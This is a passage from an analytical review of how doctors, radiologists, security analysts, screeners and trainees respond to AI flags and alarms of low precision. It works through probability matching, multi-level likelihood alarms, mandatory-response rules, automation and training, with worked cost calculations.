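Doctors who did use the AI failed to notice that its negative results were more informative than its positive ones. The dipstick test has a similar difference. According to published figures, it detects 81% of infections and correctly clears 58% of patients without one, so a positive result raises a 50% chance of infection to 66%, for example, while a negative result lowers it to 25%. Doctors allowed for this difference with the dipstick. With the AI, they responded about correctly to positive results but too little to negative ones, so they prescribed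 antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after an equally informative negative dipstick.

This is a problem for the idea that people match their responses to an AI's precision. To match, people need a reasonable sense of how often a particular kind of signal is right. These doctors knew how accurate the AI was but still treated its positive and negative results as equally informative, although they interpreted a familiar test correctly. Staff who are new to an AI tool may make the same mistake, so their response rates could differ from its precision even if they were trying to match it.

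*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, found that participants already had a roughly accurate idea of the AI's average accuracy. The paper concludes that telling such people the overall accuracy rate may do little to change how they use recommendations.

AI recommendations can also change how much evidence people want before saying yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, but were no more accurate overall. People who knew more about the task did better at it, but did not differ in how much evidence they needed.

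Benk and Miller used only one level of AI accuracy, so their experiment cannot test matching, but it does show that a recommendation can change the mix of errors without changing the total. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice that reviewers were making more false accusations and fewer misses.

### When people know that most flags are false

Radiologists may dislike an AI's false alerts without ignoring them. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI to look for bleeding in the skull (*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*). Only 12 thought false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable. About half trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it disagreed.

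Taken literally, these answers suggest that radiologists reach their own decisions and use the AI mostly to confirm them. Yet 22 of the 65 said the time spent reviewing false alerts outweighed the benefits, so many were evidently still looking at them. Twenty said frequent false alerts made them second-guess their decisions, and 21 felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI. These responses fit the over-checking in the chemical-plant experiments better than they fit matching, although a survey cannot show how many alerts the radiologists actually checked.

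Precision is much lower in security operations centres, where analysts look for attacks on computer networks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at one centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or about 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks.

Matching would work very badly at this precision. The analysts would investigate between 2 and 13 alerts a day, without regard to which were true. On average, they would find one true attack every 11 years at the lower volume and one every two years at the higher.

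As in process plants, precision depends heavily on what counts as a true alert. Another 27% of the alerts were for attempted attacks that failed, and 49% correctly detected activity that had a legitimate business reason. Counting the failed attacks as true alerts would raise the precision from 0.01% to about 27%.

Analysts seem to manage the volume in other ways. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers and other records, describes analysts who suppress whole types of alert, skim the queue by severity or rely too heavily on the severity scores from their tools. Suppressing a type of alert is an all-or-none policy, and so is opening every severe alert and no mild ones, even though the overall response rate would look mixed.

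Suppression can also be permanent. *The Exclusion Ratchet* distinguishes sorting alerts from narrowing the rule that produces them, which prevents some future alerts from ever appearing. A matcher would respond more often if those alerts became more precise, but an analyst who never sees them cannot adjust.

Limited time can also determine the response rate. A team that can investigate 500 alerts a day will open 5% of them when there are 10,000 and 10% when there are 5,000, whatever their precision. Ndichu and colleagues therefore define an "uninvestigated rate" for alerts on which nobody made a decision, separate from the rate of wrong decisions. They also found few studies conducted in working security centres, so there is little evidence on what analysts do with AI flags.

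### Simulations that assume a constant reviewer

Researchers who simulate AI-assisted review often assume that reviewers work equally well regardless of how many flags are false. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who recognise 90% of the real attacks they review. The system alone detects 98.4% of attacks and raises false alarms for 14.3% of harmless activity. If analysts review every alert, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7%, but detection also falls, to 88.5%, because they dismiss a tenth of the real attacks they review.

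Matching would make the results far worse. If 1% of the activity were hostile, only about 6.5% of the alerts would be true. Analysts who matched blindly would act on 6.5% of the real attacks the system detected, so they would catch about 6% of all attacks instead of 88.5%.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) makes a similar assumption about food assistance payments in the United States. In its simulation, an AI checks applications for mistakes before the state pays, and an experienced staff member spends five minutes on each flag. The AI flags 80% of the errors detectable from the documents, 80% of its flags are true, and staff correct 80% of the real errors they review. If staff review every flag, they correct 64% of the detectable errors.

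Chohlas-Wood tests correction rates of 60% and 100% but always keeps precision at 80%. At that precision, matching happens to predict the same correction rate as the main assumption, 80%, if staff fix every real error they act on. If precision fell to 30%, staff who matched would correct only 30% of the flagged errors, or 24% of the detectable ones, well below any rate in the simulation.

Matching is not very likely here, because the staff's job is to check each flag against the documents. But low precision would still take up more staff time. At five minutes per flag, each corrected error takes about 8 minutes when 80% of flags are true and about 21 minutes when 30% are. If staff do not have the extra time, they will leave some flags unchecked, including some that point to real errors.

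## What helps people respond better to alarms of low precision?

Some remedies make people answer more alarms, and others help them choose which to answer. Helping them choose is more valuable. At a precision of 0.25, ten extra responses picked at random catch on average 2.5 more real events and add 7.5 unneeded responses, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than three times as bad as an unneeded response. Moving ten responses from false alarms to true ones reduces both kinds of error, so it helps however bad a miss is.

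Letting people check alarms improves their choices, as the simulated chemical plant study showed. When they can't check, the most studied alternative is to change the alarm.

### Splitting one alarm into levels

An ordinary alarm sounds the same whether a measurement is just above its threshold or far above it. A likelihood alarm, which Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed in 1988, has at least one more threshold. It might show a yellow light for a measurement slightly above normal and a red light for one well above it. The device detects no more than before, but the red alarms have higher precision than the single alarm they replace, and the yellow alarms have lower precision.

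Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are true, and that a second threshold splits the 100 into 25 red alarms, 20 of them true (a precision of 0.8), and 75 yellow alarms, 5 of them true (a precision of about 0.07). Someone who matches probabilities would answer 80% of the red alarms and 7% of the yellow ones, which would include about 16 true alarms on average. Without the split, the same person would answer 25% of all the alarms, including about six true ones.

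| Policy | True alarms answered | Unneeded responses | Total cost if C = 1, M = 1 | Total cost if C = 1, M = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match, one kind of alarm | 6.3 | 18.8 | 37.5 | 394 |
| Match, red and yellow alarms | 16.3 | 8.7 | 17.3 | 182 |
| Answer red alarms only | 20 | 5 | 10 | 105 |
| Answer every alarm | 25 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

(As before, C is the loss from an unneeded response and M the loss from a missed event.)

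The matcher makes 25 responses whether or not the alarms are split into two levels. The split increases the number of true alarms answered by the number of alarms times the variance of their precision, here 100 × 0.10, or about 10. The gain would therefore be close to zero if the two levels had nearly equal precision.

If a miss is 20 times as bad as an unneeded response, even the yellow alarms are above the response threshold, so the best policy is to answer every alarm. The split still helps matchers, but it would do harm if it led people who had been answering every alarm to ignore the yellow ones.

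Bustamante and Bliss gave their 30 students an ordinary alarm in one half-hour session of simulated flying and a likelihood alarm in another. Each sounded 100 times, and 18 of those alarms were true. The likelihood alarm marked 16 of its alarms "danger", of which 14 were true, and the other 84 "warning", of which only four were true.

With the likelihood alarm, students checked 80% of true alarms instead of 56%, and 27% of false alarms instead of 54%. They therefore checked about four more real faults and 22 fewer false alarms per session. The increase in true alarms checked was larger when students were busy. If students always made the right decision after a check, these rates would have raised their alarm score under the experiment's scoring from about 44 points to 92, out of a possible 136.

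A strict matcher with the same likelihood alarm would have checked about 69% of the true alarms and 7% of the false ones, so these students still responded more often than matching predicts. The "danger" alarms were also red and higher-pitched, and this added urgency may explain some of the extra responses. It is less likely to explain the drop in responses to false alarms, because the "warning" alarms looked and sounded exactly like the ordinary ones.

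Likelihood levels help most when many alarms are worth ignoring. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays*, tested 40 students in a similar simulation. They used an accuracy score on which 0.5 means no ability to separate true alarms from false ones. When faults were rare and the alarm's reliability was 10%, the likelihood alarm raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77. At 90% reliability, the score was 0.50 with either alarm, because students responded to nearly every alarm.

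### Do more levels help?

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared alarms with one, two and three levels in the simulated chemical plant. Each of the 44 students used one of the three systems and could not inspect the containers. Students lost two points for each miss or unneeded response. Each system gave 68 alarms per 100 containers, of which about 29 were true.

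| Alarm | Level | Precision | Number of alarms | Answered on average | Matching predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 0.43 | 68 | 38 | 29 |
| Two levels | Red | 0.88 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| | Yellow | 0.29 | 52 | 12 | 15 |
| Three levels | Red | 0.88 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| | Amber | 0.50 | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| | Yellow | 0.18 | 34 | 1 | 6 |

Wiczorek and colleagues say that students with likelihood alarms matched their responses to each level. At the ends of the scale, though, the averages look closer to an all-or-none policy, because students answered every red alarm and, when there were three levels, almost no yellow ones.

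Each added level significantly reduced wrong decisions. If students chose at random within a level, the averages imply about 35 errors with one level, 22 with two and 18 with three. Most of the improvement came from a drop in unneeded responses, from about 22 to 10 and then 9.

By the same calculation, misses fell from about 13 to 12 and then 9, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only about 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference of that size.

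A two-level alarm may not reduce misses, though. Wiczorek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey in which students with an ordinary alarm responded to about 70% of alarms, while those with a two-level alarm responded to 99% of red alarms but only 31% of yellow ones. Over the same 68 alarms, those rates give about nine misses with the ordinary alarm and 10 to 11 with the two-level one, but unneeded responses fall by half, from about 27 to 13. The two-level alarm was therefore better overall in the experiment, where either error lost two points, but it would be worse if a miss were 20 times as bad as an unneeded response.

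Other results are mixed. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports no benefit from adding a level to its traffic alert. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found that graded advice from an AI may become a burden when the AI is very reliable. People's performance in searching X-ray images of bags improved when the AI's reliability rose from 70% to 80%. At 90%, it improved further with a plain "danger" or "safe" signal but got worse with graded advice. Only six people worked at each level of reliability, so the evidence is weak.

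People may also simplify an alarm that has many levels. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, ran the comparison again with 60 students. Of the 14 students analysed who had the three-level alarm, 10 ignored nearly all yellow alarms and at least 7 answered nearly all amber ones. Many were in effect using one alarm with a stricter threshold. The three-level alarm again helped students separate true alarms from false ones, but the two-level alarm did not do significantly better than the ordinary one.

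### Making the alarm harder to set off

If people treat an alarm with several levels as one strict alarm, a designer could give them the strict alarm instead. Zirk and colleagues gave one group such an alarm, with a precision of 0.69. It sounded only when the three-level version would have shown red or amber.

The strict alarm on its own missed more faults than any other system in the experiment, but the students using it missed the fewest faults overall because they answered all of its alarms.

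A strict alarm can help people catch more faults even though it sounds for fewer of them. Of the 30 faulty containers in every 100, the strict alarm sounds for about 23 and the ordinary alarm for about 29. People who answer every strict alarm catch about 23 faults. People with the ordinary alarm have to answer at least 80% of its alarms to catch as many, and students in the two experiments by Wiczorek and colleagues answered fewer than that. Probability matchers would answer 43% of the ordinary alarms and catch about 13 faults.

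So before comparing hit rates, the designer should multiply each by the share of alarms that people will answer, as with the lenient and strict settings for AI flags. If people answered every alarm, the ordinary alarm would catch six more faults than the strict one and cause about 28 more unneeded responses. It would then be the better choice if a miss were more than about five times as bad as an unneeded response.

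Zirk and colleagues doubt that many designers will choose a strict threshold, because a designer could be held responsible for an event the alarm missed. They suggest the three-level alarm as a compromise. Medicine may be an exception, since a patient's condition often worsens gradually, and a strict alarm would then sound late rather than not at all. Whether a late alarm is good enough depends on how quickly the patient deteriorates.

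### Requiring a response

A rule that people must respond to every alarm stops them from matching, provided they obey it. Manzey and colleagues recommend binding rules of this kind in places such as power plants and aeroplanes, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Their example is the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which warns airline crews about nearby aircraft. Pilots usually have to respond to its alerts whatever their precision. According to Manzey and colleagues, most control rooms in chemical plants have a similar procedure.

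None of the experiments described so far compared the same alarm with and without such a rule. The closest evidence is that the 20 commercial pilots tested by Newlin and colleagues followed their procedures whether alarms were right 60% or 80% of the time. That is encouraging, but people might find it much harder to keep following a procedure when 95% of alarms are false.

A rule to answer every alarm also stops people from using good evidence of their own. Suppose there are 100 alarms with a precision of 0.25, and a miss is 20 times as bad as an unneeded response. If each unneeded response counts as a loss of 1, answering every alarm gives a loss of 75. A nurse who could tell true alarms from false ones with a d' of 2, and used that evidence perfectly, could reduce the loss to about 49. A nurse who matched without evidence, answering a random quarter of the alarms, would raise it to about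 394. The rule gives up a modest gain from the best operators to avoid a large loss from the others, which seems worthwhile unless the manager knows that the staff are unusually good judges.

The wrong rule can lead to greater losses than matching. Suppose the precision is 0.05, an unneeded response counts as a loss of 1, and a miss counts as 10. Over 100 alarms, answering all of them gives a loss of 95, ignoring all of them gives 50, and matching gives about 52. Someone therefore has to estimate how bad each kind of error is before writing the rule, and review the rule if the precision changes.

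### Automating the response

If people should answer every alarm and cannot check any of them, a machine could respond instead. Manzey and colleagues suggest fully automating the response wherever people cannot check the alarms and a precision above 0.5 is technically feasible. They reason that people would answer nearly all such alarms anyway, as 16 of the 21 students did at precisions of 0.7 and 0.9.

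Their cut-off of 0.5 is right only if an unneeded response and a missed fault are equally bad. It is better to automate when precision is above the response threshold, which depends on how bad each error is. Suppose the automatic response shuts down a production line, and an unneeded shutdown is four times as bad as a missed fault. The response threshold is then 0.8. If a missed fault counts as a loss of 1, automatic shutdowns at a precision of 0.6 would give an expected loss of 1.6 per alarm, compared with 0.6 for doing nothing. If a miss is much worse than an unneeded response, automation is worthwhile at precisions far below 0.5.

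If nobody can check an alarm and its precision is too low to justify a response, the best policy is to ignore it every time, and the operator would be better off without it. Before removing an alarm, though, a manager should make sure it has no other use, such as helping operators keep track of a plant.

Some airport checkpoints already automate the response to alarms whose precision is far below one half. Explosives detectors mark suspicious areas on X-ray images of cabin bags. At some checkpoints a screener checks the image to decide whether the alarm is right, while at others every bag that sets off the detector goes straight to a second inspection. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, report that modern detectors catch 75% to 90% of explosives and give false alarms for 6% to 20% of bags.

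Even if one bag in a million held a bomb, only about one alarm in 67,000 would be true at the best of these figures. Inspecting every bag that sets off the alarm is still worthwhile if missing a bomb is more than 67,000 times as bad as opening a harmless bag, which it surely is. But at a false-alarm rate of 10%, staff would have to inspect 1,000 of every 10,000 harmless bags. Huegli and colleagues say that some countries still let screeners decide because false alarms reduce checkpoint efficiency.

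Letting operators judge alarms themselves also has a drawback. Huegli and colleagues tested 112 professional screeners with a simulated detector and analysed the results of 99. Screeners missed more knives when the detector marked a harmless part of a bag that had a knife elsewhere in it. People who judge an alarm may therefore overlook something the detector was not designed to find. Huegli and colleagues recommend considering automatic referral or clearer instructions.

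### Making alarms seem more urgent or more reliable

*Reversal of the Cry-Wolf Effect* (Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, 1995) tested two ways to get people to answer more alarms, with three groups of 20 people. Making the alarms more urgent raised response rates, and so did telling people that false alarms were rarer than they really were.

Neither method helps people tell which alarms are true. If greater urgency led a matcher to answer 40% of alarms instead of 25% at a precision of 0.25, the expected loss from 100 alarms would rise from 37.5 to 45 if missing a true alarm were as bad as answering a false one. If a miss were 20 times as bad, the loss would fall from 394 to 330. Urgency also works by contrast, so the effect may wear off if every alarm is made more urgent. A designer can make better use of the urgent sound by keeping it for the alarms most likely to be true, as Bustamante and Bliss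 did.

The case for misleading operators is strongest when misses are very bad. Suppose operators respond to a share of alarms equal to what they believe the precision is, and a manager tells them it is 0.75 when it is 0.25. They will answer 75% of the alarms instead of 25%. If an unneeded response counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 20, the expected loss from 100 alarms falls from 394 to 181.

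If a manager tells operators that an alarm's precision is 0.75 when it is really 0.25, operators who learn which alarms were true will soon find out. About five of the first 20 alarms will be true, and the chance of seeing so few at a precision of 0.75 is less than one in 100,000. Operators who discover the lie have reason to doubt what they are told about every other alarm, including the reliable ones. Until they discover it, they cannot judge properly when to interrupt other work or whether to ask for a sensor to be repaired.

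Lying is also unnecessary. The manager could tell operators that three quarters of the alarms are false but that they must answer every one, because missing a real problem is much worse than answering a false alarm. If the operators comply, the expected loss is 75, less than half the expected loss under the lie.

### Training, feedback and pay

People in guessing games can learn to stop probability matching. In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) ran three experiments with large financial incentives, regular feedback on performance and long practice. Many participants ended up choosing the more likely option every time, and the incentives, feedback and practice all contributed.

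Whether this works for alarms is mostly unknown. In the first chemical-plant experiment, students made slightly more correct decisions about alarms in the second block than in the first, which is consistent with practice helping. But all the students had the same training and pay, and none of the alarm experiments described so far varied incentives or feedback to see whether matching declined.

Another kind of training teaches people to recognise true alarms. In *An investigation of training strategies to improve alarm reactions* (Bliss and Chancey, 2014), 80 students watched a simulated security screen while doing a word search. Some learned to judge alarms from patterns in the sensors' activity, and others had no training. The trained students reacted faster and more appropriately.

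A second experiment, with 56 students, was less successful. True and false alarms differed in the time between a sensor's activity and the alarm, and students practised estimating such intervals by repetition alone, with feedback, or with feedback and a method for dividing up the time. None of the three kinds of practice worked better than the others, and students relied mostly on what they had been told about the system's reliability. *Training time estimation to improve alarm reactions*, which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that the students had five training sessions. The result suggests that people rely on an alarm's stated reliability when other evidence is hard to use. It does not show that such training is useless, since every group practised.

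Training by trial and error can mislead people when real dangers are rare. At a precision of 0.01, a trainee has a 37% chance of meeting no true alarm in the first 100, and so could learn that ignoring alarms is always right. That lesson would be badly wrong if a miss were 1,000 times as bad as an unneeded response. An instructor could include more true alarms in practice, but would then have to explain that they are much rarer at work. The practice scores would also need to reflect how bad a real miss is, because trainees who are penalised equally for misses and unneeded responses will learn to ignore alarms that they should answer on the job.
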